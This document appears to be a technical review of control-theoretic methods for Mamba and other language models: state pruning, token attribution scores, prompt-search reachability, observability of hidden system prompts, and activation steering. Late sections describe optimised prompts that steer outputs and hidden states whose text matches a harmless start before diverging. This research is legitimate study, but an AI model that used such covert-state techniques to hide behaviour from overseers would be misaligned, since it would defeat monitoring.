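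Once G is stored for each channel and text, one can compute the error from deleting any set of modes without running the model again. Bhattacharya compared these computed errors with those measured in running layers for 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and budget, and the median discrepancy was about one part in a million. The calculation is exact only for the state's output within one layer, so Bhattacharya measured the effect on perplexity separately.

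### The important modes change with the text

Bhattacharya used this account to ask whether the same modes matter for every text. The samples were stretches of 1,024 tokens from English prose, computer code and technical writing, and each channel kept 8 of its 16 modes. One selector picked the modes with the highest average energy m_i² on calibration text and kept them for all other texts. The other picked the modes with the highest energy in the very stretch of text on which Bhattacharya then measured the error. The gap measure is

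error with modes chosen for this text / error with modes chosen in advance

A value of 1 means that choosing again for each text does not reduce the error, and a value of 0.5 means that it halves the error. The measure was between 0.44 and 0.57 in the most affected layer of Mamba-1, of Mamba-2 and of Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model of the Mamba-1 type.

Bhattacharya then replaced one token-dependent quantity at a time with its average. The Mamba-1 column shows the median over the band of layers where the effect is strongest, and the Mamba-2 columns show the median over all layers.

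| Fixed at its average | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map B_t | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map C_t | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With B_t fixed, modes chosen in advance did almost as well as modes chosen for the text. Fixing the step size made almost no difference. This fits the equations, because B_t gives each mode its own weight, while a token's step size multiplies its writes to all the modes of a channel by the same number. The step size can favour some modes over others only through their decay, or by changing how much each token contributes.

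The effect is weaker when measured by counting which modes enter the top eight. These sets differed more between texts of different kinds than between texts of the same kind in every layer of every model, but the ratio in the pilot was only 1.28, below Bhattacharya's preset target of 1.5. The modes that change places carry a lot of energy, so the error can change substantially even when only a few modes in the set change.

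### Why the same-window selector is not a usable method

When Bhattacharya chose the modes separately for each text, the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 reached a perplexity of 11.84 with half its state, better than the unpruned model's 12.38. The pruned model did better because the selection method first ran the model over the whole text, including the tokens it was about to predict, and used the result to decide which modes to keep.

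Bhattacharya therefore presents the score as an upper bound on what choosing modes by their energy for each text could gain. A working system would have to choose from earlier tokens only, and so with less information. (The bound applies only to selectors of this kind, since one that also used the off-diagonal entries of G might do better.)

A fairer test used the first half of each text to choose the modes and the second half to test the model. Perplexity on the second half was 10.37 for the unpruned model, 12.19 with modes chosen in advance, 11.69 with modes chosen from the first half, and 10.14 with modes chosen using the tokens to be predicted. Choosing from the first half achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over choosing in advance. Choosing by type of text alone (prose, code or technical writing) achieved 2% to 6%. The modes that matter also change within a text, over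 a few hundred tokens.

### Do Hankel-style scores beat plain energy?

Bhattacharya also found that, when modes are chosen in advance, ranking them by average energy m_i² gave lower perplexity than ranking them by a Hankel-style score in all five models tested. At half the state, perplexity was 14.16 with the energy ranking and 14.52 with the Hankel-style score for the smallest Mamba-1, and 4.82 and 4.96 for Falcon-Mamba. This seems to contradict Shang and colleagues' results for Mamba-2, where keeping the directions with the largest empirical Hankel singular values worked best.

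In the Mamba-1 test, Bhattacharya's "energy" score is close to GHOST's despite its name, because it already includes the read weight and the gate. The Hankel-style score averages the writes and the reads separately, then multiplies the averages. Suppose a mode holds 10 with a read weight of 0 half the time, and holds 0 with a read weight of 10 the other half. It never contributes to the output, but it gets a high score because the separate averages of the squares are both 50. This cannot happen in a time-invariant system, where the read weight is constant.

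W_c and W_o are separate averages too, so BASS has the same weakness. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the rotation. When Shang and colleagues selected ordinary coordinates in Mamba-2, the GHOST-style score was not consistently better than state energy alone, h_i². The two were nearly equal at half the state, but at a quarter, state energy was better in three of the five models, with a perplexity of 24.47 against 62.65 in one of them.

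Other controls support this interpretation. In the smallest model, keeping half of the directions raised perplexity by 7.2% with BASS, 7.4% with W_c alone, which ignores the reads, and 79% with a random rotation. With a quarter of the directions kept, the increases were 25.4% for BASS and 28.6% for W_c alone. Most of the gain comes from keeping the directions that the model writes to most strongly, but the read vectors help more when fewer directions are kept.

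The two studies are compatible. Hankel-style scores do not reliably beat energy when one can only keep or delete existing coordinates, but rotating the state first can do much better than selecting coordinates by either score. Neither study tested balanced directions on Mamba-1, where a rotation would mix modes with different decay rates, so it is unknown whether balanced directions would beat energy there.

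The size of the differences also calls for some caution, because details of procedure can evidently shift perplexity. Bhattacharya ran GHOST on the smallest Mamba-2 with the same calibration text as the energy ranking and got a perplexity of 13.86, against 13.58 for the energy ranking, although the two criteria are almost the same. That gap of 0.28 is not much less than the 0.36 between the Hankel-style and energy rankings on the smallest Mamba-1. Bhattacharya also found that GHOST's released code deletes nothing on machines with the fast Mamba routines installed, and had to force it onto the slower path.

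The studies also differ in their texts. Shang and colleagues calibrated and tested on Wikipedia articles, so their main results do not show how well one set of directions works across very different texts. One of their controls bears on Bhattacharya's finding, because it shows that rotated directions, like individual modes, work much better when chosen for the text at hand. When they calibrated BASS on the test text itself, the degradation from halving the state fell from 7.2% to 3.5% in the smallest model and from 5.1% to 1.0% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

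A single balanced direction means little by itself, because it can depend heavily on the calibration text. Subspaces of 64 directions computed from different texts overlapped by 76% to 91%, compared with 50% for random subspaces. But individual directions within them could turn by up to 90 degrees, because many of the smaller Hankel singular values are nearly equal.

### When recall fails, is the fault in writing or in reading?

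Compression can leave the state with too little room, but Mamba-2 models can also fail when the state has enough. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied failures in two uncompressed Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompt names a person, lists a phone book, and then asks for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to remember only ten digits, which fit easily in the state. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books.

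To test whether the state held the answer, Yarden and colleagues replaced each phone number with one of 20 professions and trained linear probes on the state after the model had processed the entry. The probes recovered the right profession more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the entry had the flag. Without the flag, the information was often weak or missing before any later token read the state.

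To test whether this causes the errors, Yarden and colleagues recorded the step sizes at the ten digits of the flagged entry and substituted them for the model's own on the unflagged prompt. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the step sizes at the correct digits by a suitable constant brought accuracy close to 100%. They did not change the read vectors directly, so the model could evidently read the number once it had written it strongly enough.

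The model writes these digits too weakly because each layer computes a token's step size from that token's own vector. Earlier layers must first add the information that the digit belongs to the requested person to that vector. On unflagged prompts, a probe could reliably detect this information in the tokens' vectors only after nearly ten layers, and it appeared in the step sizes several layers later. By then the text had passed through some of the layers that matter most for recall.

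This is consistent with Bhattacharya's finding that the step size hardly affects which modes matter. B_t determines where in the state a token writes, and the step size determines how much it writes there. An average over ordinary text can miss cases where a token writes too little. Ten digits are a tiny part of the 4,096 tokens used to compute W_c, so a direction can rank among the most strongly written and still lack the number the model needs.

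## Can these measures tell which tokens steer the output?

Empirical Gramians average over thousands of tokens, so they cannot show which word of a prompt made a model answer as it did. Showing this requires a number for each token, and the control-theoretic candidate is the Influence Score. Mabrok and Zafari (2025) introduced it for image models in *X-VMamba* and applied it to Mamba language models a week later.

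### One number per token

The score of token k adds up the sizes of its linear effects on its own output and on every later output of the layer:

score(k) = |G(k,k)| + |G(k+1,k)| + … + |G(L,k)|

Here G(j,k) is the response of output j to the input at token k, with the matrices fixed, and L is the last token. The score does not include D.

Computing every pair separately takes time proportional to the square of the text's length. A backward pass is much faster. It carries a row p with one number per mode, which records how strongly all later outputs read that mode. At the last token p is zero. Each step back updates it to

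p_k = (|C_(k+1)| + p_(k+1)) |A_(k+1)|

and the token's score is (|C_k| + p_k) |B_k|.

With three tokens and modes 1 and 2 of the running example (decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, all weights equal to 1), the last token scores 2. For the second token, p is (0.9, 0.5) and the score is 3.4. For the first token, p is (1.71, 0.75) and the score is 4.46, the sum of the responses 2, 1.4 and 1.06.

The layer's equations require this recurrence. Mabrok and Zafari's printed algorithm for language models differs from it in two ways. First, it updates p to |C_(k+1)| + |A_(k+1)| p_(k+1), which applies one decay factor too few to every later output. It seems to mix the two indexing conventions for the state equation. The error hardly affects a mode with factor 0.9, but a mode with factor 0.2 gets five times the credit it should for later outputs.

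Second, the algorithm uses the write map before the layer multiplies it by the step size, so a token's step size doesn't affect its own score. This is a serious omission. Yarden and colleagues repaired failed recall in Mamba-2 by raising the step sizes at the digits the model had to remember. Under this algorithm, that change would leave the last digit's score unchanged and lower the scores of the other nine, because larger steps at later digits erase more of the earlier ones.

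### What happens to cancellation

The definition measures the size of each response after summing the modes, which can cancel. The backward pass takes absolute values of A, B and C before summing the modes, so it misses cancellation. The table shows this for A = diag(0.9, 0.5), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, −1).

| Lag | True response | Absolute values first | Algorithm as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
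| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.4 |

Changing C to (1, 1) alters the true responses a great deal but not the last two columns. In the earlier case where both decay factors are 0.9 and the input never affects the output, the score would approach 20 over a long text even with the decay applied correctly. Cancellation is not rare, either. If each of the 16 modes of a Mamba channel contributed 1 or −1 at random, the true response would typically be about 4 in size, while the score would be 16.

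The absolute values are needed because a signed row p would mix effects on different outputs, so an increase in one output could cancel a decrease in the next. The algorithm in the vision paper uses a signed p and takes the size only at the end, so it measures roughly how much an image patch changes the sum of later outputs. This is defensible because the paper's image models average their outputs over all positions before classifying. A language model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, without this averaging, yet the language paper repeats the argument about averages.

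### Heatmaps of medical images

Mabrok and Zafari first measured each patch's effect on the final state. The resulting heatmaps highlighted mostly the corners of the image, where the layer's scans start and end, because the effects of the other patches had decayed. They judged this an artefact and instead summed each patch's effect over the outputs, which they call the Jacobian method, after the matrix of partial derivatives.

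They also propose a faster Gramian method for diagonal systems. It scores a token by

Σ_i c_i² b_i² / (1 − a_i²)

averaged over channels, with a, b and c taken from that token alone. In effect it assumes that the token's own matrices stay in force forever, so the rest of the text has no influence on the score. It also uses only the diagonal of P and loses the interaction between modes. In the two-mode example it gives 6.60 for both C = (1, 1) and C = (1, −1), although the response energies are 10.23 and 2.96.

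Only the Jacobian method was tested in experiments. Mabrok and Zafari trained MedMamba, a medical image classifier, on mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells, and mapped the scores at each layer. The maps were diffuse in the first layer, but by the third they were concentrated on features such as the border of a lesion or the tissue around a mass. Changing the order in which the model scanned the image also changed the maps considerably.

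The paper describes the method as "faithful by construction", meaning that a token with a high score must strongly influence the output once observability is accounted for. The cancellation example contradicts this. A map that highlights the lesion would look sensible to a doctor even if the diagnosis didn't depend on those patches. The reported experiments don't test this dependence by altering the patches and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

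### Three language models, six tests

The language study covers Mamba models with 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and a second 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on SlimPajama, a filtered dataset. Six tests vary the sampling temperature, the type of prompt, the share of content words, the layer, the position of the key information, and small errors in the text. Each category has ten prompts or runs. Scores are usually averaged over all tokens in the prompt and the generated continuation.

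The largest differences were between layers.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Late / early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130M | 19 | 75 | 217 | 11.4 |
| Mamba, 2.8B | 43 | 190 | 283 | 6.7 |
| Mamba, 2.8B, SlimPajama | 73 | 250 | 457 | 6.3 |

Mabrok and Zafari conclude that early layers act as simple encoders and later layers do the demanding work. But the score is computed at y, before the gate and the output projection, so it depends on the scale of y, as the Hankel singular values do. Ratios between layers therefore partly reflect how training happened to divide the scale between the read map and the output projection.

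The same problem affects comparisons between models. Scores rose with size, and Mabrok and Zafari propose that the mean score grows with the logarithm of the parameter count. But their three models come in only two sizes. On reasoning prompts, the small model's mean was 127 and the two large models' means were 214 and 292, so the two models of equal size differ by almost as much as the small model and the lower-scoring large one.

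The paper also reports some findings inconsistently. According to the abstract, content words rank above function words only in the SlimPajama model, but according to the results, they do so in all three models. The test compares whole prompts, one of which is "The of and for the in the to the", so it cannot separate the effect of word type from the effect of ungrammatical text.

The abstract also reports a strong recency bias, but in the results prompt tokens score higher than the generated tokens that follow them, with a late-to-early ratio of 0.75 to 0.97. The paper bases the recency claim on a comparison between prompts, in which those with the key information at the end had a higher average score than those with it at the start (282 against 254 in the SlimPajama model). These averages are over different texts, so they do not show that late tokens matter more within a text.

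The test of small errors comes closest to validating the score. Mabrok and Zafari took sentences such as "The first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong" and removed an article, added typos, substituted a synonym or shuffled the words. The score rose by 6.2% under typos in the smallest model and fell by 2% to 7% in the SlimPajama model, which they interpret as robustness. They did not report how much the model's predictions changed. The score could fall whether the answer stayed the same or became wrong, so we can't tell from this test whether the score tracks influence. None of the six tests changes a token and compares the change in output with the score.

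### Why early tokens score high

The sum over later outputs has more terms for an early token than for a late one. Suppose a mode has a decay factor of 0.99 and constant weights of 1, in a text of 100 tokens. The first token scores 63 and the last scores 1, but the first token's effect on the final output is 0.37 and the last token's is 1. The score therefore ranks these two tokens in the wrong order for someone who wants to know what drove the next word.

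This may fully explain why prompt tokens score higher than generated ones. With ten prompt tokens, 30 generated tokens and the same matrices at every token, the late-to-early ratio would be 0.73 for a mode with factor 0.9 and 0.87 for one with factor 0.8. The measured ratios are similar. A text of 40 identical tokens would also give a similar result, though Mabrok and Zafari interpret the measured ratios as a sign that the user's prompt is the main driver of the model's output.

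### Dividing up an output

Other methods use the same responses but keep their signs. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* describes two. The first averages the response matrices over channels, adds the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiplies the results across layers. The second, Mamba-Attribution, also weights each layer's matrix by the gradient of a chosen class, so the map depends on that class.

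These maps were tested by masking 10% to 90% of an image's pixels and measuring the classifier's accuracy, which was not done for the Influence Score. With Mamba-Attribution, accuracy averaged 16.6% when the pixels marked most relevant were masked first and 39.6% when the least relevant were masked first, so the map evidently identifies which pixels matter to the classifier.

A response still doesn't account for the size of the input. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, compute each token's contribution to a layer's output vector, including the effects of the convolution, the gate and the output projection. The nonlinear function after the convolution prevents an exact split, so they approximate the split. When they retrained a model without that function, the approximation error vanished and translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard scale).

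*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts relevance propagation, which starts from the score of one chosen output, such as "negative review", and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs so that the total stays nearly the same. Each token ends up with a signed share of the score. To keep the total nearly constant, this method too treats A, B and C as fixed.

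Fixing the matrices was the most important step in their experiments, even though the fixed matrices mispredict what happens when a token changes slightly. They deleted tokens in order of relevance and measured the gap between deleting the least relevant first and deleting the most relevant first. Removing only the rule that fixes the matrices reduced the gap from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on images.

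The earlier example with h_k = 0.9 h_(k-1) + u_k² and y_k = u_k h_k shows why. With inputs 1 and 2, the second output is 9.8.

| | Drop in output if set to zero | Fixed-matrix response × input | Full derivative × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Second input | 9.8 | 8 | 25.8 |

The fixed-matrix values add up to the output and come close to the effect of deleting a token. The full derivative counts each token's several roles separately and overshoots, but it better predicted the effect of a small change. The right approximation therefore depends on whether a token is deleted or changed slightly. The Influence Score approximates neither effect well, because it holds the matrices fixed but does not multiply by the input.

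Rankings of methods also depend on the test. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a 50-token string, where each copied token should depend on its original. On Mamba-1, their method found these pairs with an average precision of up to 0.47, compared with 0.36 for plain hidden attention and 0.22 for relevance propagation. But relevance propagation did much better than hidden attention at matching words between German and English sentences. Both tests assume that the model relies on the tokens a person would expect. A comparison with human gaze, as in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), has the same limit, since agreement with people does not establish which tokens the model used.

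### Changing the model and watching the answer

Two groups intervened directly. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, ran the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then swapped in Pelé so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer. During the second run they restored one internal vector from the first and measured how much of the original answer's probability came back:

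(p_restored − p_swapped) / (p_original − p_swapped)

Across 400 facts, vectors at the last token of the subject had a strong effect in the early and middle layers and almost none after layer 46 of 64. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern was reversed. An average over tokens, like the one used in the late-to-early ratios, hides this difference.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set the last token's response to an earlier token to zero in all channels of nine consecutive layers, and recorded the probability of the correct answer on 672 facts. Blocking the response to the subject of the fact lowered this probability most in layers somewhat past the middle. Blocking it only in the third of the channels with the slowest decay had nearly the same effect, while blocking it in the third with the fastest decay did little. This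 supports one assumption behind the Influence Score, that a token affects distant outputs through slowly decaying modes.

Another of their results shows that any measure of size leaves out the direction of an effect. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. That path is the first term of the Influence Score, and its large effect is to suppress the right answer. Two tokens with responses of 1 and −1 get the same score, although raising the first input raises the output and raising the second lowers it.

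*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) proves that in an idealised deep Mamba, where layers form a continuous flow, the first token attracts all the others. But when Endy and colleagues cut the direct path from the first token to the last, GPT-2's answers changed and Mamba's hardly did. Both results can hold, because the first token could act through the tokens in between. Together they suggest that a high score for the first token is not evidence of a direct effect on the answer.

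Cutting puts the model in a condition that never arises in normal use. It also leaves the convolution untouched, so some information still gets through.

| Method | What a token gets | What researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence Score | Size of its response | Wording of prompts, but without comparing outputs |
| Hidden attention | Signed response | Pixels and words, to test the maps |
| Pitorro and Treviso | Contribution to a layer's output | Nothing; they compared with known pairs |
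| Relevance propagation | Signed share of a chosen output | Tokens and image patches, to test the shares |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Effect of restoring its vector | Internal vectors |
| Endy and colleagues | Effect of cutting its path | Connections inside the layers |

### An experiment that would validate a token score

The missing test is fairly easy to design. A researcher could take prompts whose answers the model knows, compute the score of every token, and then replace one token at a time with a plausible alternative of the same length, so that the other tokens keep their positions. Each token needs several replacements, because changing "Jordan" to "Pelé" may have a very different effect from changing it to "Johnson". For each replacement, the researcher would record the model's full set of next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, without sampling any text. *Matryoshka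 attribution* (2026) uses a similar operation inside the network. It substitutes one activation from a run on another input and measures the effect, and it treats input times gradient as an approximation to this operation.

An unsigned score should predict how far the probabilities move. A signed score should also predict whether the original answer becomes more or less likely. Tokens must be compared within the same prompt, because if prompts were pooled, a score could do well merely by rising with prompt length. Deleting tokens is a useful second check. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports several deletion measures, including the area between the curves for deleting the most and the least relevant tokens first. However, deletion leaves broken sentences, and the output may change more because of the damage than because of the missing word.

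The Influence Score also has to outperform simpler measures. One is the token's position, which alone would reproduce much of the score's pattern. Others are the size of the token's input vector and the token's exact effect on the last output, computed without absolute values inside the sum.

Testing the score in three stages would show where any failure arises. The first stage changes only the signal u in one layer and keeps the matrices fixed, so the exact responses must predict the change perfectly. A score that fails this stage has a fault in its formula, and the cancellation example already shows that this score has one. The second stage changes the token's whole vector in that layer and lets the matrices change with it. A score that passes the first stage but fails this one is missing the token's effect on the matrices. The third stage changes the word in the text, and a score that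 fails only this stage is missing the effects of the other layers. Testing ten replacements for each token in a 20-token prompt takes 200 runs of the model, which is little computation for a model with 130 million parameters.

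## What carries over to a whole language model?

The exact results so far concern one layer, from u to y, but a language model's user types and reads words, with dozens of layers in between. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes such a model as four nested dynamical systems. One runs along the tokens within a layer, and its state is h. Another runs through the layers, and its state is the set of vectors that each layer passes to the next. A slower one runs through the steps of generation, with the text so far as its state, and the slowest runs through the exchanges of a conversation. Before asking whether a model is controllable or observable, one has to choose one of these systems and define its input and output.

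### What breaks the linear theory

Rank tests and Gramians require a linear system, and the nonlinear functions between layers make the whole model nonlinear. One can still differentiate the model's output with respect to its input vectors, but the resulting matrix only describes how the output responds to small changes in those vectors for one text, and the matrix differs from text to text.

The finite vocabulary would be a problem even if every layer were linear. In the running example, mode 2 has a decay factor of 0.5. If the only allowed inputs are 1 and −1, then after ten steps the mode can hold 1,024 different values, spaced 1/256 apart between −2 and 2. These reachable states are isolated points that don't include zero, so they don't form a subspace and a rank cannot describe them. But every number between −2 and 2 lies within 0.002 of a reachable value, so reachability is still useful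 if we allow a small error.

In the linear equations, an input acts on the state at every step. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) points out that in a language model, each new token comes from either the user or the model, never both. While the model generates text, the tokens it produces act as the inputs. If it samples them at random, the same prompt can lead to different texts, so a prompt has only a probability of producing a given output. Many studies avoid this by always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In a Transformer, the state also grows with every token, so there is no fixed N at which a rank test could stop.

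### Searching for a prompt that works

The definition of reachability carries over to a whole language model. An output is reachable from a given context if some prompt makes the model produce it. The test for reachability does not carry over. In the linear case, N columns determine what all possible inputs can reach, but for a language model, the only way to settle the question is to find a prompt that works or prove that none exists.

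Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched for a short prompt to place in front of each snippet so that the model's most likely next token became a chosen target. When the target was the token that actually came next in the text, a prompt of at most ten tokens succeeded more than 97% of the time in all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). In a smaller test with 25 snippets, the search reached targets from the model's 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, it reached 46% of them for Falcon-7b. Among the targets that the search reached, unlikely tokens did not need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones.

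A successful search proves that an output is reachable, but a better search might reach outputs that this one missed. These percentages are therefore lower limits, and they cover only a single generated token.

For a proof that something is unreachable, Bhargava and colleagues turned to one attention layer. At each position, attention outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it can see. Suppose m tokens are given and a controller may add k more. Let y be the output at one position from the given tokens alone, and y* the desired output. Split y into a part along y* and a part perpendicular to it. To produce y*, the added tokens have to cancel the perpendicular part. Each of them can cancel only a limited amount γ, because its vector has a limited length and attention can give it only a limited weight relative to the given tokens. So y* is unreachable if

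length of the perpendicular part > k γ

For example, if the given tokens alone produce (3, 4) and the target is (0, 5), the perpendicular part has length 3. With γ = 0.5, five added tokens cannot reach the target. Six or more might reach it, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

The bound is probably loose in practice, since γ grows exponentially with the largest singular values of the layer's query and key matrices. It also treats the given tokens' vectors as fixed. In a full model, a prompt placed in front of those tokens changes their vectors in the first layer, so the assumption fails from the second layer on. The theorem therefore gives no limit on what prompts can do to a whole model.

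### Estimating a controllable set by sampling

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a black box and estimate reachable sets from samples. The starting point is an opening line of conversation, and the inputs are the user's messages. The output is a measurement of the model's reply, such as a formality score between 0 and 1 from a separate program. The reachable set at turn t contains every score that some sequence of messages can produce at that turn. The controllable set contains the scores reachable from every opening.

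Both definitions are relaxed to make this measurable. The relaxed versions allow a margin of error in the score (0.1 for formality), and a score counts as controllable if it is reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings, with α = 0.1 in the experiments. Scores that the sampled messages produce with a probability below some threshold p are ignored.

The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Divide the range of scores into N bins. If the messages hit a certain bin with probability p or more, then m independent samples all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such bin is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

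m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 104 samples are enough for one opening. (The theorem also requires m to be at least N.)

For the controllable set, one repeats this for several random openings and keeps only the bins that appear every time. A bin that is reachable from fewer than 90% of openings will appear in all 64 with a probability of at most about 0.1%. But 64 separate estimates, each with 95% confidence, would all be right only about 4% of the time, so each needs a much smaller δ. With the same bins and p, and a 5% allowance for wrongly kept bins, 64 openings with 198 samples each, or about 12,700 conversations, give an overall confidence of 95%. The calculation doesn't require access to the model's weights or assumptions about how it works.

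The drawback is that "unreachable" now means "rarely reached by the messages we sampled". In the formality task, each conversation began with a request for a story of a randomly chosen formality. After every reply, a message made from a fixed template gave the model its score, the target score, and whether the text was too formal or too informal. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce even the extreme scores. A gap in the controllable set therefore shows that this way of asking fails, not that every prompt would. This is consistent with the wide reach that Bhargava and colleagues found, because their search could use any string of tokens, however odd.

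### Covering the range is not the same as obeying

Cheng and colleagues ran the formality task for five turns with three small models. Without examples in the prompt, the controllable set grew over the turns, but no model covered the full range, and all three leaned towards formal text. With five examples in the first message, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

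Even the controllable models did not settle on the requested score and often overshot it, although the feedback gave their exact error. The median error of Qwen3-4B, the most accurate of the three, was 0.09. Larger models did better, but without examples the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was still off by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random.

The results also varied by task. When the task was to write a sentence with a given average word length, the controllable set covered 61% of the range for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. But when the task was to produce an even or an odd number, Qwen3-4B was the only model that covered both outcomes and always gave the kind requested.

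For a linear system, the proof of controllability also supplies the inputs that reach a target. A generative model may be able to produce an output without reliably producing it on request. The image generator FLUX-s could produce the whole range of colour saturation, but the saturation it produced had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the saturation requested. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B usually answered the even-or-odd request correctly, but it failed from enough openings that the task did not count as controllable.

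### Does the text reveal the state?

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, ask the matching question about observability. (The version published in 2025 has the title *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*. "Feelings" is their half-joking name for internal trajectories that the output does not reveal, and they do not suggest that the models are sentient.)

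They take the state to be the last c tokens, where c is the length of the model's context window. Each generated token enters this window and pushes out the oldest one, so an observer who has seen t generated tokens knows the last t entries of the state, and after c tokens knows the whole state. All the vectors inside the network are functions of the window, so an observer with the weights could compute those too. Kalman's term for finding the present state from past outputs is constructibility. The observer needs to see the prompt to know the earlier states as well.

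The proof is almost trivial because the model writes its output directly into its state, whereas a linear system outputs only a reading C h of its state. Liu and colleagues assume greedy decoding, but the argument also works for random sampling if the observer sees the sampled tokens. In a Mamba model, the state h can retain traces of text from arbitrarily far back, so an observer needs the entire text to compute h exactly.

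The argument fails when there is a hidden instruction, because part of the state then never appears on the screen. Providers often put such an instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Liu and colleagues tested how much the output reveals about hidden prompts by combining 100 different one-token hidden prompts with the same user prompt and counting how many led to identical text for as many as 100 generated tokens. The largest group of hidden prompts with the same output contained 35% of them in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. With hidden vectors that did not correspond to any token, the largest groups were 70% in GPT-2 and 15% in LLaMA-2-7B.

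The hidden prompts almost always led to different internal trajectories, even when the text was the same. The difference was lost when the model reduced its scores for all possible tokens to a single choice. An observer who saw the scores could have told most of the cases apart.

Unlike in a linear system, the choice of inputs strongly affects observability in a language model. Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt to distinguish between 1,000 hidden tokens in GPT-2, and the largest group with identical output shrank to 1% of the tokens. That group still contained more than one token, so even this prompt did not make the model observable.

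Two hidden states of a language model that have produced the same text so far also may not keep doing so. In a linear model with an N-dimensional state, two states that produce the same N outputs under the same inputs will always produce the same outputs. But Liu and colleagues constructed hidden vectors under which a language model's text matched the text from a harmless start for a while and then diverged from it.

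### Steering vectors as an added input

Prompts are not the only way to influence a model. In activation steering, a researcher leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Write z_k for the activation vector at layer k and φ_k for everything the layer does to it. Steering then gives

z_(k+1) = φ_k(z_k) + u_k

This has the form of a controlled system, with layers in place of time steps. The input u_k has as many entries as the state and acts directly on each entry of the state, so the write map B is the identity matrix. A researcher who can choose u_k freely can set z_(k+1) to any value in a single step, so the system is trivially controllable, whatever φ_k is.

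Steering can therefore reach states that no prompt produces. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so the states they produce can be listed, but no list can contain every activation vector, because these vectors form a continuum. The gap remains on a real computer. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take about 10^19,728 values, but there are only about 10^4,699 prompts of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so almost none of the possible vectors can come from such a prompt.

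This count shows that prompt experiments cannot establish what a model will do under steering, because steering can put the model into states that those experiments never produce. It does not measure how far a steered state is from the nearest state that text can produce. In the example with inputs of 1 and −1, zero was unreachable but only 0.002 away from a reachable value.

### Treating the layers as a linear system

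Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, bring linear theory back by way of derivatives. They intervene only at the last token. Around a typical activation vector, a small deviation d_k develops approximately as

d_(k+1) = A_k d_k + u_k

where A_k is the matrix of derivatives of layer k. This is a time-varying linear system that runs through the layers. In principle, every new text needs new derivatives, which would make the method far too slow for use during generation.

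They found that the derivatives for different texts resemble one another, which they call local linearity. In the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, they computed A_k for 50 inputs at each layer and compared the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 even when all the prompts concerned the same subject. A single set of matrices is therefore a decent approximation for the early and late layers but a rough one for the middle layers. The comparison covers only the strongest few directions, so it gives little information about how the layers treat the many weaker ones.

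With one matrix per layer, we can use the linear quadratic regulator, a classical method from control engineering. It finds the inputs that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared input sizes. It accounts for how each layer passes a change on, so it can place the inputs where they are most effective. Suppose that a layer doubles any deviation in a certain direction, and that we want a deviation of 1 after the input that follows the layer. Adding everything after the doubling takes an input of 1, so the energy, which is the sum of the squared inputs, is 1. Adding 0.4 before the doubling and 0.2 after it also gives 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, but the energy is only 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2.

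The target comes from two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones. The difference between their average activations gives a direction v_k at each layer, scaled to length 1, and v_kᵀ z_k measures how strongly the feature is present. If b_k is the desired strength, the controller adds

u_k = (b_k − v_kᵀ z_k) K_k v_k

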